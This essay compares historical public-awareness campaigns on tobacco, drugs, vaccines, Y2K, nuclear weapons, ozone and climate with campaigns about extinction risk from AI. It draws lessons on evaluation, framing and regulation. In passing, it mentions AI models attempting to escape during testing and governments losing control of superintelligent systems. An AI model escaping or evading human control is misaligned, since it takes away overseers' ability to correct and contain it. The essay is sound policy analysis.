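In 1950, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, published studies showing that people with lung cancer were much more likely than other patients to have smoked heavily. Newspapers reported the findings, and some smokers acted on them without a campaign to prompt them. The number of former smokers in the United States rose from 7.7 million in 1955 to 19.2 million in 1965, though some must have quit for other reasons, such as cost.

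Tobacco companies responded by promoting doubt. In December 1953, the heads of the largest American firms met in New York and agreed to work with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. The following month they published an advert, *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, in more than 400 newspapers. In it, they said there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer and promised money for research. As long as the question seemed open, smokers had a reason to carry on and politicians to wait, so the companies did not need to convince anyone that smoking was safe. An executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product." Lawsuits in the 1990s made many such documents public, and in 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

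The US Surgeon General, Luther Terry, dealt with the doubt by choosing his experts carefully. He appointed a committee of ten, left out anyone who had already taken a public position on smoking, and let the tobacco industry veto candidates. The committee reviewed more than 7,000 articles and concluded in January 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who believed smoking caused cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968.

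Surgeon General Luther Terry's committee on smoking and health excluded anyone who had already taken a public position on the issue. The same rule would keep Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun off an AI panel, because both have taken sides. Such a panel would be harder to dismiss than an open letter, but it would have less evidence than Terry's committee, which could compare death rates among smokers and non-smokers. An AI panel could not compare worlds with and without superintelligence.

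Campaigners who liken AI companies to tobacco companies are accusing them of paying to have a known danger denied. So far the comparison is weak. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, whereas tobacco executives were still denying under oath in 1994 that nicotine was addictive. Surveys also show that AI researchers disagree among themselves without being paid to. The closest parallel is Jacob Coxon's claim that executives are more frightened in private than they admit to the press. To prove the accusation, campaigners would need something like the tobacco memos, such as internal documents in which a company acknowledged a risk it was telling the public to ignore.

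### Free airtime, taxes and bans

The fairness doctrine required American broadcasters to present both sides of controversial issues. In 1967 anti-smoking campaigners complained to the Federal Communications Commission that stations showing cigarette adverts should also give free time to anti-smoking ones, as The Week's *Quit-smoking ads are being put out* recounts. The commission agreed, and stations then showed roughly one anti-smoking advert for every three cigarette adverts. Cigarette consumption per adult fell while the anti-smoking adverts ran.

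Congress then banned cigarette adverts on television and radio from January 1971. Stations no longer had to give free airtime to anti-smoking adverts, so most of those disappeared too, and cigarette consumption per adult rose for the next few years. An AI campaign could make the same mistake by winning a ban on a practice it depended on for publicity.

In 1988, California voters approved an extra tax of 25 cents a pack, and some of the money paid for an advertising campaign that began in 1990. According to the National Academies, adult smoking fell from 22.7% in 1989 to 18% in 1993, about twice as fast as in the country as a whole. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the adverts, because smokers were also paying more. *Ending the Tobacco Problem* (Institute of Medicine, 2007) cites a re-analysis of one state campaign that adjusted for price and estimated that the campaign cut the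 smoking rate by 6% in relative terms, which would lower a rate of 20% to 18.8%.

Research on second-hand smoke, which grew in the 1980s, gave the non-smoking majority a personal reason to want smoking laws. Congress banned smoking on short domestic flights in 1988 and on nearly all domestic flights two years later. AI campaigners can make a similar argument, since most people would have no say in a risk that a few companies took. But non-smoking passengers could smell the smoke and lost nothing from a ban, whereas people who like using AI would expect to lose something if its development slowed.

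### What the truth and Tips adverts achieved

Two of the best-studied anti-smoking campaigns are truth, which was for teenagers, and Tips From Former Smokers. A 1998 legal settlement between tobacco companies and 46 states paid for the foundation that launched truth nationally in 2000. In one advert, teenagers piled 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters to represent a day's deaths from smoking. Many other adverts showed how the industry had hidden the harms of smoking.

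Farrelly, Davis and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence of a dose-response relationship between "truth" antismoking ads and youth smoking*, used a survey of about 50,000 school students each spring from 1997 to 2002. The foundation had not assigned the adverts at random, but some media markets received many more than others. If the adverts worked, smoking should have fallen further where students could see more of them, and it did. Farrelly and colleagues adjusted for cigarette prices, income and state spending on tobacco control. Smoking among students fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002, and they estimated that it would have fallen only to 19.6% without the campaign. The campaign's share of the decline was therefore

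(19.6 − 18.0) / (25.3 − 18.0) ≈ 22%

This is roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates such programmes. It rates the campaign "promising" but advises some caution, because school programmes or local laws could have affected the results.

Philip Morris ran a campaign telling teenagers not to smoke. Wakefield and colleagues report that young people who had seen more of it were more likely to say they might smoke in future. One theory is that the adverts gave teenagers few reasons not to smoke other than their age, which made smoking look like a forbidden adult pleasure. People should therefore judge an AI company's safety adverts by their effect on viewers, since the company may gain from looking responsible even if the adverts change nothing.

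The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) launched its anti-smoking campaign, Tips, in March 2012. The adverts showed real people with illnesses caused by smoking, including a man with a hole in his throat where his voice box had been, and gave viewers a number to call for help. In *Effect of the first federally funded US antismoking national media campaign*, McAfee, Davis and colleagues (2013) surveyed 3,051 smokers before and after the first three months. The share who had recently tried to quit rose from 31.1% to 34.8%. They estimated that this meant 1.64 million extra attempts nationwide, and 220,000 people who were still not smoking at the follow-up. The study had no comparison group, so Tips may not have caused all of the increase.

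Murphy-Hoefer, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign and Smoking Cessation*, had a better design. They followed 9,653 smokers from 2012 to 2018 and compared media markets and periods with more and fewer adverts. An average quarter of advertising, equivalent to everyone in a market seeing 12 adverts, raised the share of smokers trying to quit by 3.9 points. They credited Tips with 16.4 million attempts over the seven years, of which about a million lasted at least a year. By this stricter standard, the 2012 campaign produced about 104,000 lasting quits, less than half the earlier figure of 220,000. (The CDC paid for the study and employed most of the team.)

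Only about 6% of the extra attempts to quit led to lasting success, so a campaign that counts pledges or signatures may overestimate its lasting effect. The $8 million Protect What's Human campaign might have given adults in its five states about as many views as Tips gave smokers in one quarter, but Tips ran again every year. Tips also featured people who could show what smoking had done to them, which a campaign about extinction can't do.

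The CDC also tested Tips in a randomised regional trial. *Increasing the dose of television advertising in a national antismoking media campaign* (McAfee, Davis and colleagues, 2015) found that smokers made more attempts to quit in the media markets that received extra adverts.

### How much of the decline came from messages

In the mid-1960s, 42% of American adults smoked. By 2025, 9% did, according to *America finally crushed smoking—then defunded the playbook* (Stobbe, 2026). Stobbe attributes the decline to taxes, higher prices, smoking bans, education campaigns and changing social attitudes.

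Tips could account for roughly a tenth of the fall in adult smoking between 2012 and 2018. The smoking rate fell from about 18.1% to 13.7%, or 4.4 percentage points, and a million lasting quits among about 250 million adults equals 0.4 points. This estimate doesn't adjust for smokers who relapsed after the first year, or for people who never started smoking because a parent had quit.

Some smokers died, others switched to e-cigarettes, and fewer teenagers took up the habit, so laws didn't necessarily account for the other nine-tenths. Laws and messages also reinforce each other, because adverts can win support for a tax and the tax can pay for more adverts, as in California. Wakefield and colleagues found that adult smoking often fell when governments combined campaigns with taxes or smoke-free laws, but that without a comparison group it was difficult to tell what each had contributed.

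A government can easily end a campaign it runs. Tips went off the air around September 2025, after the Trump administration laid off the staff who ran it. In the first half of 2026, calls to a group that runs helplines in 19 states were 25% lower than a year before, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Efforts to help smokers quit stall under Trump* (2026). Calls also fell by 25% in California and 18% in New York, although both states kept some anti-smoking adverts running. Cuts to federal funding for state programmes may explain part of the drop. Cigarette taxes and smoking bans stayed in force, which is a good reason for an AI campaign to seek a law rather than a publicly funded awareness programme.

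### The anti-drug campaign

Between 1998 and 2004, the US government spent nearly $1 billion on the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign. The campaign had professional advertising agencies, television and radio time, and support from community groups. It failed, and the failure is well documented because Congress ordered an evaluation.

Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues interviewed a national sample of young people at home in four rounds, with 8,117 in the first and 5,126 in the last (*Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths*, 2008). They asked which adverts the young people remembered, whether they used marijuana and whether they intended to. They also checked whether seeing adverts in one round predicted attitudes in the next, since an effect has to come after its cause (Hornik and Jacobsohn, *The Best Laid Plans*, 2009).

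More than 94% of respondents remembered at least one anti-drug message a month, and the typical respondent remembered two or three a week. But marijuana use did not fall between 2000 and 2004, and respondents who had seen more adverts were no more opposed to it.

Some results suggested that the campaign did harm. Of those who saw fewer than four adverts a month, 82.3% said in the next round that they definitely intended to avoid marijuana, compared with 78.4% of those who saw twelve or more. Those who saw more adverts in the third round were also slightly more likely to have started using marijuana by the fourth. The evidence of harm is much weaker than the evidence that the campaign had no benefit. Most analyses showed no effect in either direction, and the lower end of the confidence interval for first-time use was zero. Young people who remembered more adverts may also have differed in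 ways that the researchers could not adjust for.

Hornik and Jacobsohn suggest that the adverts implied drug use was common. A 13-year-old who sees two adverts a week about refusing marijuana might conclude that everyone else is being offered it. They also point out that young people already heard many anti-drug messages at school and at home, so about a minute of adverts a week added little.

The government later renamed the campaign "Above the Influence" and changed its theme to independence. Michael Slater and colleagues found that young people who saw the new adverts were less likely to start using marijuana, according to a passage quoted by Drug Policy Facts. Like Hornik's study, theirs relied on people's own reports of what they had seen and done, so it deserves the same caution.

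An AI campaign could make a similar mistake by telling viewers that every company and country is racing towards superintelligence. That might be accurate, but viewers could conclude that the race is normal and that nobody can stop it. Campaigns that complain of public apathy risk suggesting that most people are apathetic. The comparison has limits, because teenagers may have tried marijuana to fit in, but no viewer can decide to build a superintelligence. The advice on evaluation applies more directly. Without an evaluation, the government could have cited the campaign's 94% reach as evidence of success.

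### Swine flu and the epidemic that never came

Vaccination should suit campaigns well because people need to act only once or a few times. Wakefield and colleagues cite a review in which four of six childhood vaccination programmes that used mass media substantially increased vaccination. But *Effective approaches to public engagement with global health topics* describes a rigorous trial in Burkina Faso in which 20 months of radio messages about child health changed little.

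In the American swine flu programme of 1976, experts persuaded the government to act against a danger that didn't arrive. In February a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and around 200 others at the base had caught it. Health officials advised President Gerald Ford to have the whole country vaccinated. He announced the plan in March after meeting experts including Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the inventors of the two main polio vaccines.

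No other outbreak followed. Vaccinations still began in October, and more than 40 million people had the injection within ten weeks. Officials stopped the programme in December because some of those people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. Researchers later estimated that the vaccine caused about one extra case per 100,000 people.

Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reported in a 1978 review for the government that experts had privately put the chance of an epidemic at between 2% and 20%. No epidemic came, which is consistent with forecasts that low. The government's mistake was to decide in March both to make the vaccine and to give it to everyone. It could have made and stored the doses, then waited to see whether the virus spread. Sabin came to favour this plan, but officials had not agreed in advance what evidence would make them change course.

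The range of probabilities that experts gave for a flu pandemic in 1976 resembles the one that AI researchers now give for extinction, so AI campaigns also have to ask for drastic action against something that probably won't happen. They can learn from Neustadt and Fineberg by proposing measures in stages, with a date for reviewing each. A government could build the means to inspect data centres before it decides whether to halt any training. Waiting is riskier with AI, though, because doctors can count flu cases as the disease spreads, while a government might get no such warning before losing control of a superintelligent system.

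### The MMR scare

In February 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield (not the Wakefield who reviewed media campaigns) and colleagues published a paper about 12 children with bowel problems and developmental disorders, most of whom had autism. The paper raised a possible link between these conditions and the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). At a press conference, Wakefield recommended giving the three vaccines separately.

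Large studies soon found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism. One, published in 2002, covered more than 500,000 Danish children. But British journalists kept reporting the subject as a dispute between two sides. Coverage peaked around the same time, partly because the prime minister, Tony Blair, wouldn't say whether his baby son had received the vaccine. In a 2002 survey by researchers at Cardiff University, 53% of people thought equal coverage of the two sides meant there was equal evidence for each. Only 23% knew that most of the evidence favoured the vaccine. Experiments on false balance have since produced similar misunderstandings.

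MMR vaccination among two-year-olds in England fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04, and measles returned. In 2004 the journalist Brian Deer revealed that Wakefield had received money from lawyers who hoped to sue vaccine manufacturers. The Lancet retracted the paper in 2010, and Wakefield lost his right to practise medicine. Vaccination did not return to its earlier level until about 2012.

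The MMR scare is a poor analogy for the dispute over AI risk, because scientists could settle the MMR claim by studying hundreds of thousands of children, and AI researchers have no such test for extinction. AI campaigners may see themselves as the vaccine experts and LeCun as the dissenter who gets too much airtime, but their opponents could just as easily cast them as Wakefield, who frightened the public with a claim that most of his profession rejected. The scare does show that a frightening claim can spread widely on very little evidence, so public alarm doesn't prove that a campaign is right. A campaign that exaggerates could also do damage that takes years to undo.

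### Y2K, when people acted

To save memory, many early programmers stored years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. In the 1990s, engineers warned that this could disrupt banks, power stations and hospitals. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on checks and repairs. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, and many people decided the warnings had been a hoax.

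Some faults got through. A computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Engineers had also found and repaired many other date errors before the deadline, which is direct evidence that the problem was real. Sceptics had a good argument too, because Italy and South Korea started late, spent much less than the United States or Britain, and had few serious failures. Either the United States and Britain wasted some of their money, or Italy and South Korea benefited from repairs that software suppliers had already made, or both.

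A successful AI campaign would face the same doubts. If governments banned superintelligence and no catastrophe followed, the public could not tell whether the ban had prevented one. Y2K was an easier problem in most respects, because it had a fixed date, engineers understood the fault, and each company could protect itself by repairing its own software, whereas no company can protect itself from a competitor's superintelligence.

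Y2K engineers were able to show sceptics the errors they had repaired. AI developers could keep a similar public record of dangerous behaviour they caught during testing, such as a model's attempt to escape, and of what would probably have happened if nobody had stopped it.

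## What scientists' warnings about nuclear war, ozone and climate achieved

Nobody can escape a nuclear war or a damaged ozone layer by changing their own habits, so the scientists who warned of these dangers, and later of climate change, asked the public to support government action, as AI campaigners do now. The ozone campaign helped produce a treaty that worked. Nuclear campaigners got treaties that did less than they wanted, and climate campaigners got agreements that, by 2025, had not stopped global emissions from rising.

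### From the atomic scientists to the test ban

Some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb were among the first to campaign for limits on it. Meyer's *How to Save the World* recounts how they formed the Federation of American Scientists, lobbied politicians and tried to educate the public. They wanted civilians to control atomic energy at home and an international body to control it abroad. Congress set up a civilian commission in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control. Public concern lasted only a few years, until people in the West came to fear the Soviet Union more than nuclear war.

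In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. Its 11 signatories warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully. Like the 2023 statement on extinction from AI, it had famous signatories but no detailed policy proposals. The manifesto's main result was the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met privately from 1957.

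Campaigners against nuclear testing had a specific demand and a harm that parents could picture, because radioactive fallout was turning up in milk and children's teeth. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition for a test ban signed by more than 9,000 scientists. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned all tests except those underground. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both superpowers, so the campaign was not the only reason for the ban.

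The test ban did more to reassure the public than to restrain governments. Meyer notes that the number of tests rose afterwards because the superpowers kept testing underground. Yet opposition to nuclear weapons declined sharply from the mid-1960s, according to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*. Some activists were exhausted, others left to oppose the Vietnam War, and many people thought the treaty had ended the crisis.

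### The freeze movement

Fear of nuclear war returned in the early 1980s, as Ronald Reagan's government built new weapons and some of its officials talked about surviving one. Overpeck (2012) recounts in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* that one official recommended makeshift shelters and said that "if there are enough shovels to go around, everyone is going to make it".

Doctors were well placed to tell the public that medicine could do little for survivors of a nuclear war. In 1980 the American cardiologist Bernard Lown and his Soviet colleague Yevgeny Chazov founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War to spread that message. After the group won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985, critics pointed out that Chazov had signed a letter condemning the Soviet dissident Andrei Sakharov. Chazov's involvement had helped show that both countries faced the same danger, but it also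 exposed the group to criticism over Soviet politics.

Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, started the largest American campaign. Peace groups had been asking the United States alone to stop making nuclear weapons. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg suggested in 1979 that they ask both superpowers to freeze the testing, production and deployment of these weapons, because she expected most Americans to agree. Polls in 1983 found average support of 72%, with 20% against. In 1982, nine of the ten states that voted on the freeze approved it. Nearly a million people rallied in New York that June by Wittner's count, or 750,000 according to a Macmillan textbook.

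Many supporters of a nuclear freeze distrusted the Soviet Union. Overpeck reports that by 1982 up to eight in ten Americans supported a freeze, and about as many suspected that the Soviet Union would not honour one. Engagious heard a similar worry about China in its focus groups on AI. Distrust of a rival doesn't necessarily stop people from supporting a treaty, but it gives opponents an easy argument.

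Many people supported a nuclear freeze without having heard of the campaign for one. Maar reports in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that 60% of respondents to a *Newsweek* poll in March 1982 favoured a freeze, but 43% had not heard of the campaign.

### Why the freeze faded

By the late 1980s the movement had almost disappeared from view. Falling support for the idea did not start this decline, since average support was almost the same in 1983 as in 1982.

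Reagan at first attacked the nuclear freeze campaign, claiming that foreign agents had helped to start it, although the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union was directing it. His staff also considered imitating it. In a White House memo that Maar found, an aide argued that the administration would have to adopt the language of a freeze to win over any significant part of the movement.

In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a plan to shoot down incoming missiles. It offered voters protection without requiring them to trust the Soviet Union. Maar argues that the plan took away the freeze campaign's momentum, and that politicians had also weakened the campaign by using its popularity to win elections and then compromising in Congress. The House passed a freeze resolution that spring, but the Senate rejected one. News coverage fell quickly after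 1983. Meyer (2012) writes in *Froze and reversed the nuclear arms race?* that Reagan ran for re-election "as a born-again arms controller". He won in a landslide.

Star Wars can't fully explain the collapse, because large protests continued through the autumn of 1983. NuclearBan.US's *Economic Pressures and the INF Treaty* dates the collapse to the months after Reagan's re-election, when the campaign lost most of its activists.

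Meyer's explanation covers both events. He argues that mass movements decline when governments appear able to manage a problem, even if they have not solved it, because protest then seems less urgent. He offers this to correct accounts like Anthony Downs's, in which the public gets discouraged or bored. September's White House accord on voluntary AI safety measures could calm the public as Reagan's change of tone did, whether or not it makes AI safer.

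### How much credit the freeze deserves

Wittner gives the movement a lot of credit. In April 1982, shortly after senators introduced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983, he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, said he had incorporated the demands of physicians, scientists and anti-war groups into his thinking. In December 1987, he and Reagan signed the INF Treaty, which abolished their countries' land-based medium-range missiles.

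Other historians and campaigners point to different causes. *Peace through strength* (Peterson, 2011) reports that Reagan had belonged to a group that favoured international control of atomic energy as early as 1945, so he may have needed less persuading than the protesters thought. NuclearBan.US, itself a campaign group, says American nuclear policy did not change at all between 1981 and 1984, and suggests that later boycotts of weapons companies helped to produce the treaty. Its claim about policy is too strong, because Congress held up money for the MX missile in December 1982. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) credited the freeze movement with that delay.

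The evidence for the movement's influence is strongest for Reagan's change of language, which came within weeks of the resolution and which his staff discussed in private. The evidence that it helped bring about the treaty is weaker. Reagan had no willing partner in Moscow until the movement was already shrinking, and Gorbachev's praise for Western activists is imperfect evidence because he was also trying to win over Western opinion. Even a conservative activist complained that the peace movement had "co-opted the administration", though Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, considers that an exaggeration.

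### *The Day After* and nuclear winter

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC showed *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Overpeck gives an audience of about 100 million, while *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) gives more than 80 million. Freeze groups organised viewing parties and sent speakers to local stations. But ABC refused to run one anti-nuclear group's advert during the film or for 48 hours afterwards. Reagan's secretary of state appeared straight after the film to say that American policy already aimed to prevent such a war.

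Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film *The Day After* was broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, nuclear war was more prominent in people's minds, and they were more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. They also rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war lower, and were less confident that they personally could help prevent one.

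Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak suggest that the publicity affected them, which is plausible since people had argued about the film for weeks. Other news may also have contributed. Three days after the broadcast, Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on missiles in Europe as new American missiles arrived in West Germany.

Support for the freeze did not change, according to a George Washington University poll that Overpeck cites. This is compatible with the household survey, because the film could make people think more about nuclear war without changing what they wanted done about it. Most Americans already supported a freeze, so there were also fewer left to persuade. Salience rose and perceived efficacy fell, so a campaign would have needed to measure both, as well as support, to detect these effects.

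GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023) features a book by the television producer David Craig, who argues that *The Day After* helped end the Cold War. Reagan watched the film at Camp David in October 1983 and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed", according to The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America*. But in the same entry he resolved to maintain a deterrent, and Overpeck found no immediate effect on his foreign policy. The film may have deepened Reagan's dislike of nuclear war, but he took it as a reason to continue his existing policy.

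In autumn 1983, the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues warned of a "nuclear winter". They calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to freeze much of the land, and Sagan raised the possibility of human extinction. He described the findings in a Sunday magazine weeks before the scientific paper came out. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider calculated a much milder cooling, which people called "nuclear autumn". Sagan damaged his credibility in 1991 by warning that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt farming in Asia, which it did not.

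More recent models have again found that a large nuclear war could cause severe cooling and famine, so later critics who called nuclear winter a hoax were wrong. Still, Sagan gave a disputed calculation a prominent place in his case against nuclear war, which didn't depend on it because such a war would kill many millions of people even without the cooling. AI campaigners take a similar risk if they tie their case to one forecast, such as a date for superintelligence.

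### How the ozone campaign succeeded

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators. They argued that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. At a press conference, they warned that losing 10% of the ozone could cause 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, and called for CFC sprays to be boycotted and banned.

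According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), manufacturers responded to the ozone warnings with full-page newspaper adverts questioning the science, and a trade magazine suggested Molina and Rowland were Soviet agents. Some of the sceptics who attacked ozone science had also defended tobacco.

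Some companies then began to abandon CFCs. In June 1975 SC Johnson, which makes household products, announced that it had removed CFC propellants from its production lines, while an executive elsewhere in the industry wanted to wait for a longer study. Other brands followed SC Johnson and advertised their sprays as safe for the ozone layer. CFC emissions from sprays fell by about 41% before the federal ban took effect, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978).

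The figures are stronger evidence than a poll, because they record what companies and shoppers did. But switching was easy, since shoppers could buy a pump spray or a roll-on deodorant instead, often for less. Companies could also see a ban coming, because Oregon had already passed one. Public concern probably explains the timing of the switch, and low prices probably explain why shoppers resisted it so little.

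After the aerosol ban, the public and the press lost interest, although refrigerators, air conditioners and foam still used CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, describe how the effort to regulate those uses stalled. Scientists lowered their estimates of ozone loss, Reagan's government had little enthusiasm for regulation, and the chemical company DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes. By the mid-1980s, CFC use in other products had grown by more than it had fallen in sprays.

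In May 1985 British scientists reported that a large share of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. NASA's pictures of an "ozone hole" were much easier to understand than a downward trend on a graph. Nobody had yet proved that CFCs were responsible, but environmental groups demanded a phase-out within ten years.

DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, changed its position on regulating them in 1986. Its scientists had calculated that growing production would cause significant ozone loss, and its managers expected strict American rules unless the industry acted. CFCs had also become barely profitable, while substitutes might sell for five to ten times as much. Customers wouldn't pay that price while CFCs remained on sale, so DuPont needed governments to restrict them.

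Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. They agreed to halve production and imports of certain CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993). They later strengthened the treaty repeatedly. Andersen and colleagues report that by 2017 countries had phased out 99% of the substances it controls, and that the ozone layer should recover this century.

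*Clean Air Warrior*, by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), gives part of the credit to a scandal. The NRDC, which had campaigned against CFCs from the start, told reporters that the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, wanted people to wear hats and sunglasses instead of phasing out CFCs, and it says industry resistance then subsided. The story broke in 1987, after DuPont had accepted limits on production, so it can't explain DuPont's decision, but it may have helped to discredit the treaty's remaining opponents.

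Public concern about the ozone layer achieved most in the 1970s, when it cut the use of CFC sprays and showed companies that the government was prepared to ban a product. That made later threats of regulation believable. But the Montreal Protocol also needed the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole and a dominant producer that expected to profit from the move away from CFCs. Substitutes made the treaty practical but didn't guarantee it, because they were more expensive than CFCs and not yet ready for sale.

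In 1975, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. It announced a full phase-out in 1988. DuPont's promise didn't specify how much evidence it would require or who would judge it. AI companies that promise to stop if their models become too dangerous should specify both in advance.

### Why climate warnings achieved less

Unlike AI researchers, climate scientists agree about the danger they warn of. In June 1988 NASA's James Hansen told the US Senate that global warming had begun, and governments set up the UN climate panel the same year. Scientists have since warned repeatedly that countries must cut emissions. Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015, yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by roughly two-thirds between 1990 and 2025. They would probably have risen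 further without climate policies and cheap solar panels.

Surveys regularly find that around six in ten Americans are worried about climate change, but few name it when Gallup asks what the country's most important problem is.

Al Gore's 2006 documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* was one of the most successful attempts to change public opinion on climate change. In the months after its release, the share of Americans who attributed global warming to human activity rose from 41% to 50%, according to The Conversation's *Ten years on how Al Gore's An Inconvenient Truth made its mark*. Other news could account for some of that rise.

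Nolan (2010), in *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases*, studied the film's effect on cinema audiences and students. After watching it, viewers knew more about climate change, were more concerned and were more willing to reduce their emissions. But a month later, the students' willingness had not necessarily led to action.

Two other studies suggest that such effects fade. In one, described in The Conversation, purchases of carbon offsets rose by 50% in areas where cinemas showed *An Inconvenient Truth*, but were little different from elsewhere a year later. In the other, Howell surveyed British viewers of another climate film, *The Age of Stupid*, three times. They became more concerned and more motivated, and felt more able to act, but these effects were gone 10 to 14 weeks later. The viewers were also much more concerned about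 climate change than the general public, so the results can't show how the film would affect a sceptic.

None of these studies counted people who changed careers or started organisations because of a film. The founder of the website Skeptical Science, who wrote The Conversation's article, started the site after *An Inconvenient Truth* made him think about climate change. A film that permanently affects one viewer in 100,000 could matter even if everyone else forgets it, but an ordinary survey would not detect that effect.

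Some people blame Al Gore, a former Democratic vice-president, for making climate change a party issue. The sociologist Robert Brulle found that polarisation fell after the release of Gore's film, An Inconvenient Truth, and that the public was divided mainly because Democratic and Republican leaders disagreed. Party division also makes climate laws fragile. In 2022 Democrats passed large subsidies for clean energy with no Republican votes, and in 2025 Republicans cut many of them.

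### Whether memory of war made nuclear warnings vivid

Trippenbach and colleagues of the Seismic Foundation argue that people rarely respond to warnings about extinction from AI because nobody has experienced anything like it. The success of anti-nuclear campaigns seems to contradict this, but they reply that nuclear war was not remote from human experience, since people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and many millions remembered the Second World War.

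Weapons tests and government policy fit the rises and falls in public concern about nuclear war better than memories of the Second World War do. If those memories were the main reason people responded, concern should have been highest just after 1945 and faded as they did. It fell within a few years, but rose in the 1950s, fell again from the mid-1960s and reached a new peak in the early 1980s, even though most Americans alive in 1983 had been born after the war.

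Memory may still have helped, because campaigners in 1983 could show people what had happened to a real city. If so, it was one of several conditions that let a new missile or a careless speech cause alarm. A better test would compare how people born before and after the war answered the same poll in the early 1980s.

The ozone campaign is harder to reconcile with the argument. Americans stopped buying CFC sprays even though nobody had ever lived without an ozone layer, but they already knew about skin cancer. A warning about something unprecedented can therefore succeed if it involves a familiar harm, which suggests that AI campaigners should explain what losing control of AI would do to hospitals or electricity supplies.

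Trippenbach and colleagues also say that *The Day After* changed opinion and policy on nuclear weapons. There is reasonable evidence that the film made the issue more salient, but only weak evidence that it changed policy.

### How the three cases compare with AI

| | Nuclear war | Ozone | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Two destroyed cities, and fallout from tests | Pictures of the Antarctic hole, and a known link to skin cancer | Heat, fires and floods, which also have other causes | Hacking and harm from chatbots, but no catastrophe |
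| Expert agreement | High on the horror of war, low on how to prevent it | Growing, but incomplete when governments signed the treaty | Near-unanimous that humans are the main cause | Low on the chance of catastrophe |
| Cost of the remedy | Little money, but a feared loss of security | Low for sprays, higher for refrigeration | High, and spread across the economy | Lost benefits and a feared loss of security |
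| Who must be bound | Mainly two superpowers in the 1980s | A few large producers, then nearly every country | Nearly every country and industry | A few companies and countries now, perhaps many later |
| Time available | Unknown, as war could start at any moment | Decades | Decades, with damage growing meanwhile | Disputed, from a few years to many decades |

Expert agreement seems to matter less than AI campaigners might expect. Climate scientists have agreed for decades without getting the emissions cuts they recommend, while governments signed the ozone treaty before anyone had proved what caused the ozone hole. The cost of the remedy and the number of countries and companies involved seem to matter more, though three cases can't establish a rule.

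AI looks more like climate than ozone in terms of cost. DuPont expected to earn more from substitutes than it had from CFCs, whereas no AI company has a more profitable product to sell in place of superintelligence. Some measures would cost little, such as requiring companies to report escaped models. But these could have the same effect as the aerosol ban, which was useful but led the public to stop paying attention while most of the problem remained.

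Only a few companies can train the most advanced AI models, which is an advantage for campaigners. The Montreal Protocol gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade with those that stayed out, and an AI treaty could similarly restrict trade in advanced chips. But AI would be harder to monitor. Negotiators could count missile launchers from satellites and identify the factories that made CFCs, whereas a copy of an AI model fits on a few hard drives, so inspectors would have to monitor the data centres that train and run it. If training becomes much cheaper, there will be more data centres to find.

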